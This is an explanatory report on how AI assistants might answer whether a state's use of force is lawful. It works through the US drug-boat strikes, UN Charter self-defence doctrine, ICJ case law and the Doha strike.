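# How AI assistants should answer questions about whether a government's current use of force is legal

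## The legal questions behind "is this strike legal?"

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions from the public, with or without searching the web. People use them to follow the news, including wars. For example, a user might read that one country's aircraft hit a target in another country that morning, and ask whether the strike was legal. At that point, reporters may not know who died, the government behind the strike may have given one sentence of justification or none, and no court will have reviewed it.

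Much of the reply depends on the assistant's default, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for something else. A developer could make neutrality the default, so that the assistant describes the competing views fairly and endorses none of them. The developer could instead have the assistant state the legal tests, apply them to the known facts, and point out which unsettled facts or disputed rules would change the result. Or the developer could have the assistant refuse to assess legality, perhaps while suggesting where else to look.

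Weighing these options requires knowing what the user is asking, and "legal" can refer to at least four bodies of rules. The law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*), found chiefly in the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force. The law on the conduct of hostilities (*jus in bello*, or international humanitarian law) governs how a state may use force once fighting has begun, including whom and what its forces may attack and what care they must take to protect civilians. Human rights law forbids states to kill arbitrarily and is the main standard where there is no armed conflict. Domestic law, meaning the country's own constitution and statutes, determines whether the officials who ordered the strike had the power to do so. In the United States, this depends on the division of war powers between the president and Congress.

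The answers to the four questions can differ. A state lawfully defending itself can still commit war crimes, an invader that plainly breaches the UN Charter may fire only at soldiers, and a parliament can approve a war that the Charter forbids. An assistant that answers only yes or no has therefore chosen one of the four questions for the user, usually without saying which.

### One campaign, four disputes

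Since 2 September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean Sea and the eastern Pacific that the US government says carry drugs for cartels. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that at least 81 vessels had been destroyed by 1 December 2026. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) describes a strike on 30 November. The campaign is a useful example because it raises all four questions and is the sort of event people ask assistants about. A US military chatbot has given a judgment on one of the boat strikes.

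The government has stated its position mostly in brief notices to Congress, social media posts and remarks by officials. Its fuller reasoning is in a classified opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Critics have therefore had to respond without seeing the full argument. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued to obtain the opinion. The ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* says the public has a right to know how the government justifies the killings.

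The government justifies its resort to force as self-defence. Its notices to Congress described the cartels' trafficking as "an armed attack against the United States", and its representative told the UN Security Council that the operations were consistent with Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. The president's first letter to Congress added that some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat, a phrase that echoes a disputed doctrine about striking armed groups on another state's territory. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets out the counterarguments. An armed attack requires at least a use of force, which normally means physical coercion by military means. Shipping narcotics does not meet that definition, however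 many people the drugs kill or however many shipments are counted together. Lethal force was also unnecessary, on this view, because the Coast Guard had long stopped such boats, detained the crews and seized the cargo, and was still doing so in 2025, when drug seizures were running at a record pace. The unwilling-or-unable doctrine concerns force on another state's territory, but the boats were in international waters.

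The argument over the conduct of hostilities begins with the government's classification of the situation. It told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, meaning a conflict between a state and an organised armed group, and that the people on the boats are "unlawful combatants". The classification matters because in an armed conflict a state's forces may kill members of the enemy group because they belong to it, without waiting for them to threaten anyone.

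Lawyers test that classification by two criteria developed by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia: how organised the group is, and how intense the violence. *Operation Southern Spear*, an essay in the online national security law journal Just Security, lists the signs that judges have looked for. For organisation, these are a command structure, a headquarters, some control of territory, and the ability to plan and carry out military operations. For intensity, they include the number and spread of armed clashes, the use of heavy weapons and the number of civilians who had to flee. The essay finds neither criterion met, because the cartels exist to make money from crime and only the United States has used military means in its dealings with them. The US government argues in its statement to the Security Council that the cartels are "armed, well organized, and violent", with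 extensive paramilitary capabilities, and it bases its claim of armed conflict on the cumulative effect of their hostile acts. However, a declassified US intelligence assessment from April 2025 described one of the groups, Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang on the US list of terrorist organisations, as decentralised and loosely organised.

Even if the government is right about the armed conflict, there is a second dispute over whether the crews are lawful targets within it. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In the standard example, a civilian who drives a lorry full of ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, but one who drives it from the factory to a port is not, because too many steps separate the journey from any harm. The critics argue that a man steering a boatload of cocaine towards unknown buyers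 is even further removed. The Intercept (2025) reported, citing two officials, that the government's classified opinion treats the drugs themselves as military targets because their sale earns revenue for the cartels. A later Justice Department memorandum, on the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, went further and named "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as a form of direct participation. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects that reading. The Defense Department had itself concluded, in its campaign against the Islamic State, that the drivers who took the group's oil to market were civilians.

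The first strike also raised the narrower question of whether it was legal to kill its two survivors in a second strike. The law on the conduct of hostilities protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, wounds or shipwreck. PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) reported legal experts' view that a follow-up strike on survivors would have been a crime. Which crime again depends on whether the situation is classified as an armed conflict. *Operation Southern Spear* insists that there can be no war crime without a war, and that the crime to consider is murder. The reported facts also changed. Early reports described the two men clinging to wreckage. A later account put them on board and in contact with other cartel boats, which would have weakened their claim to protection. Then some members of Congress who had watched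 the video described two shirtless, unarmed men on a capsized piece of hull, with no radio. An assistant answering in each of those weeks would have had to apply the same rule to different facts.

Critics think the strikes should be judged entirely under human rights law. If there is no armed conflict, the state may take life only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and when lesser means will not work. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, applied that standard to the boat strikes and called them violations. Navies and coast guards already have rules for such encounters. They may board vessels without nationality, and the US Navy's handbook covers warning shots and disabling fire in counter-drug work. The government makes little attempt to meet the human rights standard. It maintains that the law of armed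 conflict governs instead, so no one need show that each crew posed an imminent threat. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has also made the practical argument that interdiction had failed to stop the trade and destroying the boats would succeed. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* replies that efficiency does not justify killing. This question therefore depends almost entirely on whether there is an armed conflict, and a careful answer would tell the user so before going into the detail.

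Whether the president has authority under domestic law is a separate question, with its own legal terms. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the government relies on the president's power, asserting in the classified opinion that he can order the strikes. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to keep presidents from going to war without its approval. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. According to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, the first strike was on 2 September 2025, the White House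 reported it on 4 September, and the 60 days ran out on 3 November without any authorisation.

As the strikes continued, a senior official said in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* that the operations "do not rise to the level of 'hostilities'", because drones carried out most of them and the boat crews were too far away to endanger any American. That view has some precedent. A 1975 State Department letter defined hostilities as exchanges of fire with opposing forces, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations over Libya fell short of the term, partly because US troops ran little risk. Members of both parties in Congress objected at the time. The essay responds by citing a House committee's explanation that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was "somewhat broader in scope".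 It also lists earlier strikes from a safe distance that presidents did report as hostilities, including the missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and the first Trump administration's strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. It adds that it is hard to see how the United States can be in an armed conflict that allows it to kill the crews, but not in hostilities that require it to consult Congress.

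The two claims are less contradictory than they sound, because one uses a term from international law and the other a term from an American statute, and the same word can mean different things in each. But the drafting history makes it difficult to hold both claims together, and a user who asks about one meaning can easily get an answer about the other.

Congress could settle at any time whether the strikes are legal under US law. In October 2025, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end the campaign. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could still stop the strikes through the annual defence bill. No such vote would change whether the strikes are legal under the UN Charter or human rights law.

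Expert opinion on the four disputes is lopsided. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* reports that international lawyers outside the administration have overwhelmingly concluded that there is no armed conflict and no legal basis for killing the crews. An assistant would misdescribe the debate if it gave both sides equal weight, but it should still explain the government's case.

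### The Charter tests in order

When a government strikes another country's territory, the first legal question is usually whether it was allowed to use force there at all. The analysis follows a settled order, starting with the prohibition on force and then turning to three possible justifications.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits member states, in their dealings with other countries, from threatening or using force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Whether it applies depends on whose forces acted and where. A government that shoots at its own citizens at home may break human rights law, but it does not breach Article 2(4). The article almost always applies when one state's forces fire a missile into another state's capital. The boat strikes are harder to classify, because a boat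 without nationality on the high seas belongs to no state's territory, so lawyers can argue over whether Article 2(4) applies. President Gustavo Petro of Colombia, however, accused the United States of violating his country's sovereignty in its territorial waters. If he is right about where that strike happened, the question becomes much more serious, and reliable coordinates would help greatly to answer it.

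**Consent.** A state may invite foreign forces in, and force within the terms of the invitation does not violate its sovereignty. An assistant needs to establish who consented, whether they spoke for the state, what they agreed to, and whether the agreement still stood when the strike took place. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought a case against Uganda in the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal judicial body, Uganda argued that its troops were there by agreement. The Court found in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005) that Congo had not consented to their presence from August 1998 onwards, apart from a limited exception for one border region. The Congolese president's public statement in late July 1998 was ambiguous, but the Court noted that a state needs no particular formalities to withdraw its consent. An assistant should therefore look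 for the host government's most recent statement, since an old basing agreement proves little once the host has told the troops to leave.

**Security Council authorisation.** Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the fifteen-member Security Council may determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39), order measures short of force such as sanctions (Article 41) and, if those would be inadequate, take military action (Article 42). In practice it authorises willing states to act, and NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya relied on such an authorisation. Regional organisations also need the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action. This step is the easiest to check, because it depends on whether the terms of a public resolution cover the operation. A resolution that only condemns an armed group or demands a ceasefire does not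 authorise force.

**Self-defence.** Most governments that strike without an invitation or a resolution rely on Article 51. It preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence if a member state suffers an armed attack, until the Security Council has done what is needed to keep the peace. Collective self-defence means helping another state that is under attack. The claim has several conditions, and a strike must meet all of the first three.

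A claim of self-defence requires an *armed attack*, which the UN Charter does not define. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force is enough. Others hold that only the graver uses of force count, which would exclude a border skirmish or a single shot. There is also disagreement over whether an armed group with no state behind it can commit an armed attack. The deciding facts are what happened, who did it, how much damage it did and, if a state is to be held responsible, what that state had to do with the attackers. Courts do reject such claims. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice rejected the United States' argument that its support for armed opponents of the Nicaraguan government was collective self-defence of neighbouring countries, and found that the United States had unlawfully used force.

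The response must be *necessary*. This condition comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, rather than from the text of Article 51. A state may use force only if nothing less will stop the attack or prevent the next one. Necessity therefore depends on whether the attack was over, whether police action or negotiation was available, and whether anyone tried either. The Coast Guard's record is evidence that the boat strikes were unnecessary.

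Customary law also requires the response to be *proportionate*. A state may use the force needed to end the attack, even if it causes more casualties than the enemy did, but it may not answer a raid on a border post by occupying half the attacker's country. Proportionality depends on the operation's scale, duration and targets. In the Congo case, the Court found that the preconditions for self-defence did not exist, and that the size and length of Uganda's intervention made it a grave violation of Article 2(4). Users may also meet the word "proportionality" in the law on the conduct of hostilities, where it means weighing the expected harm to civilians in a single attack against the military advantage. A war that is proportionate as self-defence can still include attacks that are disproportionate in this sense.

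A state that acts in self-defence must report its measures to the Security Council immediately. On the usual view, failing to report does not by itself make the force unlawful, but it suggests that the government did not take its own legal claim very seriously. If there is a letter, it is worth finding because it commits the government to a particular justification, often more exact than anything its ministers have told the press. An assistant with web search can then test that justification instead of guessing at one.

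When a state strikes first, people argue most about *imminence*. Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", and some states and scholars hold that a state may not act before then. Others accept that a state may act against an attack that is about to happen, and they usually cite a case from 1837, when a British force crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Upper Canada. The encyclopedia entry *Caroline affair* recounts how, in the correspondence that followed, the US secretary of state Daniel Webster said Britain would have to show a need for self-defence so immediate and overwhelming that it left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still quote this strict standard, which does not cover a threat that may mature in a year or two. Some governments have argued for a looser reading where the weapons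 are devastating or the attackers hide their preparations.

To judge whether an attack was imminent, one needs to know what the other side was about to do, how soon, and what the striking state knew at the time. That information is mostly secret, and governments tend to release the parts that help them. An assistant can usually report that a government has claimed an imminent attack and whether it has published anything to support the claim, but the assistant can seldom tell whether the claim is true.

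An assistant can still apply the law when some of the facts are unknown. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, with exceptions, and a state that relies on an exception has to support it. If a government has bombed another country without that country's consent or a Security Council resolution, and has given no account of an armed attack, an assistant can accurately report that nothing yet on the public record would make the strike lawful. It would also have to say what sort of evidence could make it lawful.

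### Who decides

There may never be a ruling by a competent body on whether one state's use of force against another is legal. A user might still expect an assistant to wait for one, since within a country such a body often exists. For example, a person who wants to know whether a tax is lawful can look up the judgment.

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority. States can do this in advance by making a general declaration, which the court's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) describes as a unilateral act. A state that has made no declaration does not have to appear on this basis. States can also end their declarations, and the United Nations' official list marks those that have lapsed or ended. The United States gave notice ending its own in October 1985, while Nicaragua's case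 against it was under way. Treaties can give the court jurisdiction over particular disputes, but no court has a general power to summon any state that uses force.

The Security Council can act faster, and its decisions bind every member. But decisions of substance need nine votes, including those of all five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so any one of the five can block a resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council decisions on peaceful settlement, but not from decisions on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto measures against its own strike or an ally's, and we can infer little about whether a strike was lawful from the absence of a resolution condemning it. The veto can also block enforcement of the Court's judgments, because a state that wins there has to turn to the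 Council if the other state doesn't comply. The General Assembly, where every member has one vote and none has a veto, may discuss a use of force and recommend action, but it cannot give a binding judgment.

Individual victims can also sue in national courts under national law. The Maritime Executive's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue U.S. Government Over Drone Strike on Their Vessel* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the crew of a fishing boat were suing over an airstrike that had injured at least two people. Such a suit may produce valuable evidence about one boat, but the court need not rule on whether the United States was entitled to use force against the cartels.

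When the International Court of Justice does have jurisdiction, it can issue urgent interim orders. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April 1984, and the Court issued an order on 10 May. In the Congo case, it issued one twelve days after the request. The orders set out what the parties must do or avoid while the case continues, but they don't decide whether the use of force was legal. The Court didn't rule that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua until 27 June 1986. By then the United States had refused for more than a year to take any further part in the case. In September 1991 the Court removed the case from its list at Nicaragua's request, before setting any compensation.

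The Congo case was much slower. Congo filed on 23 June 1999, and almost six and a half years later, on 19 December 2005, the Court ruled that Uganda's invasion was unlawful. A newspaper reader might have wondered whether the war was legal in August 1998, more than seven years before that ruling. After the ruling, the two governments negotiated over compensation for a decade without success. On 9 February 2022 the Court awarded Congo 325 million dollars, to be paid in five annual instalments.

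## Self-defence against armed groups in another state's territory

Uganda defended its invasion of Congo before the International Court of Justice as a response to the Allied Democratic Forces, a rebel group that raided Uganda from the Congolese side of the border. It never claimed that the Congolese army had attacked it. Many of the strikes people now ask assistants about, such as Pakistan's in Afghanistan, follow this pattern. An armed group attacks a state, which then uses force on the territory of another state whose government may have had nothing to do with the attack.

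Lawyers dispute these cases more than any other part of the law on resort to force, because the rules deal with relations between states and an armed group is not a state. A state that strikes without the host state's consent needs a justification that holds against the host, even if it kills only members of the group. The striking state explains its action by what the group did but has to justify a breach against the host state, a mismatch that *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (O'Connell, Tams and Tladi, 2019) calls "asymmetry".

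If the law never allowed a state to use force against armed groups in another state's territory, it would have to put up with their raids from any neighbour that could not police its own border. But if such force were easy to justify, a country could lose the Charter's protection because an armed group had moved in. Governments once had several possible justifications, including hot pursuit and reprisal, but O'Connell and colleagues find that these have fallen out of favour, which leaves self-defence. The debate has therefore narrowed to what "armed attack" means in Article 51 and who can commit one.

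### Attribution to a state

On the most restrictive view, only a state can commit an armed attack, so a group's attack counts only if the law attributes it to a state. Supporters of this view reason that Article 51 is an exception to the ban on force, and that because the ban binds states, only a state's breach can trigger the exception.

The rules for attributing a group's acts to a state are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Article 8 covers a group that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 9 covers people who take over necessary government functions because the official authorities have collapsed or disappeared. Article 11 covers acts that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

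The International Court of Justice has set a very high standard of control. In the Nicaragua case, it had to decide whether the United States was responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras, the rebels it supported. The Court held in 1986 that the American part in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations, even if "preponderant or decisive", was not enough to make the United States responsible for the abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

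The main advantage of this view is that outsiders can test it by looking for evidence of orders and control, and a host that gave no orders is safe. Its main drawback is that it covers few attacks. *Self-defence and non-state actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) applies the three articles to the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Available information does not show that any state instructed or controlled Hamas. Hamas governed Gaza, but it had pushed out the Palestinian Authority and was not filling a temporary gap. Neither the Authority's silence afterwards nor the congratulations that Iran's president reportedly sent amounted to adopting the attacks. On this view, therefore, the attacks gave Israel no right of self-defence despite their scale, a result that Tsagourias regards as legal paralysis.

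### Substantial involvement

A state can also help an armed group a great deal without controlling it. Article 3(g) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression covers both sending armed bands to carry out attacks as serious as those of a regular army and a state's "substantial involvement therein". On a natural reading, a state that helps enough has itself committed the armed attack, and the victim may respond against that state.

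The ICJ accepted in the Nicaragua case that Article 3(g) reflected customary law, but it read "substantial involvement" narrowly. It held that giving rebels weapons or logistical or other support is not an armed attack, although it may be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention. A state whose neighbour arms rebels against it has therefore suffered a wrong but may not respond with force in self-defence. Judge Stephen Schwebel disagreed with the court's reading. He thought that Nicaragua's help to the rebels in El Salvador, which by his account included arms, training, command facilities and sanctuary, was substantial involvement. Judge Robert Jennings also objected, complaining that a state could apparently do almost anything short of attacking with its own forces and face no lawful response in self-defence.

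The drafting history partly supports the broader reading. According to Tsagourias, "substantial involvement" replaced the narrower "open and active participation", and the drafters meant the new phrase to cover even toleration of a group. Practice has also moved in that direction. When the United States and the United Kingdom reported their 2001 operations in Afghanistan to the Security Council, they stressed the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, conclude that a broader understanding of substantial involvement has become more accepted since then.

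Nobody has established how much help is substantial, however, and a mistake would be serious because a state that is substantially involved becomes an attacker, which makes its own army a lawful target. If toleration is enough, a government's air bases could become lawful targets because it lets exiles keep an office in its capital. The victim also can't rely on the broader reading when the host is merely weak, since a government that has lost control of its border region is not involved in the group's attacks.

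### What the Court left open

The Court has had two good opportunities to say whether a group acting alone can commit an armed attack. It came close to saying no in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel argued that the barrier was a measure of self-defence. The Court replied that Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence in the case of an "armed attack by one State ...", and that Israel did not claim a foreign state was responsible for the attacks against it.

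That sentence seems plainly to endorse the attribution view, but the Court also gave a second reason, which was that Israel controlled the territory and the threat came from inside it. Those who favour a wider right say the opinion depends on these unusual facts. JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, calls the paragraph "linguistically ambiguous". Several judges were unhappy with it at the time. In *Separate opinion of Judge Higgins*, Higgins (2004) agreed that the wall broke humanitarian law but disagreed with the Court on self-defence. In a passage that JUSTICE quotes, she wrote that she could not understand why an occupying power should lose the right to defend its civilians at home against attacks from the territory it occupies.

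Uganda's claim of self-defence gave the ICJ a second opportunity to address the question, in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). The judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government had taken part in the rebels' attacks, and concluded that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. They declined to decide whether, and on what conditions, the law allows self-defence against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". The judgment therefore leaves open whether Uganda could lawfully have attacked only the rebels on Congolese territory.

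Koroma (2005), in *Declaration by Judge Koroma*, thought the Court's finding reaffirmed its earlier case law and was consistent with Article 51. Kooijmans (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, also thought the majority had kept to the view that self-defence requires an attack by a state, but he regretted it. Where a government has lost all authority over part of its territory, he wrote, it would be "unreasonable" to deny the victim self-defence "merely because there is no attacker State". Simma (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*, agreed with Kooijmans and said the restrictive reading "ought urgently to be reconsidered". Both pointed to two Security Council resolutions adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which recognised the right of self-defence without mentioning an attack by a state.

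Kooijmans and Simma took a wider view of who can commit an armed attack, but they still voted with the majority against Uganda. They thought the operations close to the border in August 1998 might have counted as self-defence, but that Uganda went far beyond what was necessary and proportionate when it took the airport at Kisangani, deep inside Congo, and advanced further. An assistant should therefore check whether a strike would be unlawful on every view before it tells a user that the answer depends on a deep disagreement among lawyers.

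The Court has expressly left undecided the general question of self-defence against armed groups, though the majority's language favours the restrictive view. It would therefore be wrong to tell a user that the Court has either ruled out or accepted such self-defence.

### The unwilling or unable doctrine

In September 2014 the United States began bombing the armed group Islamic State in Syria. The Syrian government had not consented, and it was fighting Islamic State itself, so nobody could plausibly call it the group's sponsor. The United States therefore argued, in a letter to the Security Council, that states must be able to defend themselves when the government of the country where the threat is located is "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory.

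Two publications from 2012 had prepared the way. According to *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, by Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, an article by the American law professor Ashley Deeks argued that state practice increasingly supported limited defensive force in such cases. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, drew up principles after discussions with government and military lawyers from several countries. Under the Bethlehem principles, a host state counts as unwilling if it refuses to agree to a "reasonable and effective plan of action" against the group, and the striking state needs a "reasonable and objective basis" for its conclusions. Stahn (2025), in *Save in the Common Interest*, points out that this is a lower standard than clear and convincing evidence, and that outsiders can rarely check that basis.

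The best argument for the doctrine is that force in self-defence must be necessary. Bombing the attackers is unnecessary if the host state is able and willing to arrest them, but it may be the only way to stop the next attack if the host is not. The legal scholar Noam Lubell, whom Brunnée and Toope quote, therefore regards the doctrine as an extra limit on force and not as a new permission. He is right if a group can commit an armed attack by itself, because the doctrine then requires the victim to try the host first. But for anyone who thinks that only states can commit armed attacks, the doctrine permits force that was previously forbidden. Much of the disagreement over whether the doctrine is cautious or radical comes from this difference.

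Brunnée and Toope accept that states can defend themselves against armed groups, but reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine as a statement of current law. Traditionally, a state that failed to stop a group from using its territory was responsible for that failure, and the victim could take countermeasures short of force. Under the doctrine, the same failure exposes the host state to bombing. Even a government that has done everything it could is left to choose between consenting to foreign strikes and being struck without its consent. "Unwilling" and "unable" also have no agreed definition, and the state that wants to strike decides whether they apply. Stahn adds that a host may appear unwilling simply because it prefers police work or negotiation to military force.

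Tsagourias, who disagrees with the attribution view, finds another gap in the doctrine. It describes when a strike might be necessary but does not explain why a host state that has attacked nobody must legally tolerate it.

### Counting states and reading silence

A rule of customary law needs widespread and consistent practice, and a belief among states that the practice reflects the law. Whether the doctrine has become law therefore depends partly on how many states support it, and counts differ. Brunnée and Toope discuss a survey from October 2016 that classed ten states as explicitly in favour, three as implicitly in favour, nine as ambiguous and four (Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela) as opposed.

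They consider that count too generous and accept only five supporters, of which four are clear (the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey) and one is ambiguous (the United Kingdom). Their objections show how much such a count depends on the compiler's judgment. The survey counted the United Kingdom because its prime minister, David Cameron, had used the phrase in public, but none of three British letters to the Security Council contained it. It counted Germany, although Germany relied in its letter on the narrower ground that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria and the Syrian government no longer had effective control there. It also counted Russia, which had used the argument for its own operations in the Caucasus but later maintained that the intervention against Islamic State in Syria was illegal.

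Since then, more states have taken positions on both sides. Stahn's examples of states that accept both parts of the doctrine are Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Austria and Norway accept it at least where the host state has lost control. Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Sri Lanka and Venezuela have opposed it or denied that it is customary law, and China has said that counter-terrorist operations abroad should have the host state's consent.

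In February 2021 Mexico convened a meeting on the subject under the "Arria formula", which allows members of the Security Council to hear views informally. Tsagourias quotes India as saying there that it is "irrelevant to the existence of the right of self-defense" whether an attack comes from a state or a non-state actor. This supports the view that an armed group can commit an armed attack, but it does not by itself show what a host state must have done, or failed to do, before another state may bomb its territory.

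These counts leave out most of the UN's 193 members, so both sides try to claim the support of the rest. Brunnée and Toope give considerable weight to the Non-Aligned Movement, a loose grouping of 120 states, which declared in September 2016 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". But the declaration does not mention the doctrine. India and Azerbaijan belong to the movement, as do Iran and South Africa, which the 2016 survey listed as implicit supporters. The declaration is good evidence of a general mood against wider rights to use force, but counting it as 120 votes against the doctrine would be a stretch.

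Some supporters argue that the states that said nothing acquiesced, because the operations in Syria were public, the letters to the Security Council set out legal claims, and most governments did not object. On the usual view, though, silence counts as acceptance only if a state could have objected and the circumstances called for it to do so. A government could easily have welcomed the defeat of Islamic State without having any opinion on the legal theory. Governments would also have struggled to know which theory to object to, since France's letter invoked Article 51 in general terms and several Arab states that took part gave no explicit legal justification.

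The Security Council did little to clear this up. In November 2015 it called for "all necessary measures" against Islamic State, but only in compliance with international law, and its resolution did not authorise force under Chapter VII or mention Article 51. Stahn concludes that the resolution left room for the arguments of both supporters and critics. In 2018 the 33 members of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about after-the-fact claims of self-defence in counter-terrorism and asked for a more open debate, so it is hard to treat them as having tacitly accepted such claims.

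The critics have the stronger argument. Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, has also stressed the doctrine's uncertain legal status, and the published counts do not show the broad agreement that customary law requires. But the wider proposition that an armed group can commit an armed attack has much more support. Brunnée and Toope describe it as widely accepted, and Stahn finds that states recognise it more commonly than before. An assistant that treats the two propositions as one will either overstate the support for the doctrine or understate the support for self-defence against armed groups.

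### An armed attack by anyone

Tsagourias accepts the wider proposition but tries to justify it without the doctrine. Article 51 refers to an armed attack without saying who must commit it, and the right of self-defence is older than the Charter's ban on force. Tsagourias concludes that the right is an independent rule, not an exception to the ban. On this view, the ban binds only states, but the right arises from the fact of an armed attack, whoever commits it. The victim state may then use force against the attacker, wherever the attacker is.

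A strike on an armed group abroad still infringes the host state's sovereignty, which Tsagourias treats as a separate question from the right to strike. Tsagourias argues that the right comes from the group's attack, and that Article 21 of the articles on state responsibility excuses the incidental wrong to the host. Article 21 provides that an act is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence. On this view, the host need not have been unwilling, unable or involved. The argument fits the wording of Article 51 and supplies the legal explanation that Tsagourias finds missing from the unwilling or unable doctrine. It also has some support in treaty practice, since the African Union's 2005 defence pact includes armed force by non-state actors in its definition of aggression.

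The excuse in Article 21 may not cover bombing a group in another country. Under Article 26 of the same articles, nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside. Article 21 therefore cannot excuse the bombing if it breaches the ban on force as well as the host's sovereignty, and if that ban is peremptory. Tsagourias answers that hosts have generally complained of violated sovereignty and not of a prohibited use of force, that a strike aimed only at a group may lack hostile intent towards the host, and that only the ban on aggression is clearly peremptory. The last point is contentious. O'Connell and colleagues describe the ban on force itself as peremptory, and in the Nicaragua case the ICJ quoted the International Law Commission's description of it as a "conspicuous example" of such a rule. The Commission also left open how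 Article 21 affects third states, and the host is a third state here.

If the right to self-defence no longer depends on the host state's behaviour, only necessity and proportionality are left to limit the use of force. Stahn considers both too easy to interpret loosely. Kooijmans and Simma showed in Uganda's case that judges can apply them strictly, but most strikes never come before a judge.

### The Doha strike

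On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft attacked senior Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh report that the officials were staying in temporary diplomatic quarters and that Qatar was mediating between Hamas and Israel. Qatar's foreign ministry called the strike a "flagrant violation of sovereignty and international law". Israeli officials presented it as counter-terrorism and self-defence against a non-state actor.

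The attack of 7 October 2023 is the obvious candidate for the armed attack that self-defence requires, and it was easily large enough. Even after it, states disagreed about whether Israel could invoke self-defence. According to Stahn, the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Malta recognised the right, while Jordan, Pakistan and Brazil questioned it because Hamas is a non-state actor and Israel an occupying power. We will assume, for comparison, that Israel's status as an occupier does not rule out the claim.

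If only a state can commit an armed attack, the strike was unlawful, because there is no public evidence that Qatar instructed or controlled Hamas on 7 October or adopted the attack afterwards. Only new evidence of that kind would change the result.

On the Court's reading, supplying weapons does not amount to substantial involvement, so giving officials somewhere to stay can hardly do so. The broader reading, which includes toleration, would give Israel a stronger argument, but Israel would still have to connect Qatar to Hamas's attacks and not merely to its politicians. The argument would also go further than Israel needed, because it would make Qatar an attacker and its armed forces a lawful target, whereas Israel said its target was Hamas.

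Under the unwilling or unable doctrine, the dispute is about whether Qatar was unwilling to act, since its government fully controls its territory and was clearly able to. A supporter of the strike might say that Qatar was unwilling because it accommodated Hamas officials when it could have arrested or expelled them. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh reply that this would treat mediation as harbouring, and that states would become reluctant to host peace talks if doing so made them targets. The Bethlehem principles suggest a more factual approach, which is to establish whether Israel asked Qatar to act against these men and how Qatar responded. The narrower German argument would not cover the Doha strike, because Hamas had not taken any part of Qatar from its government.

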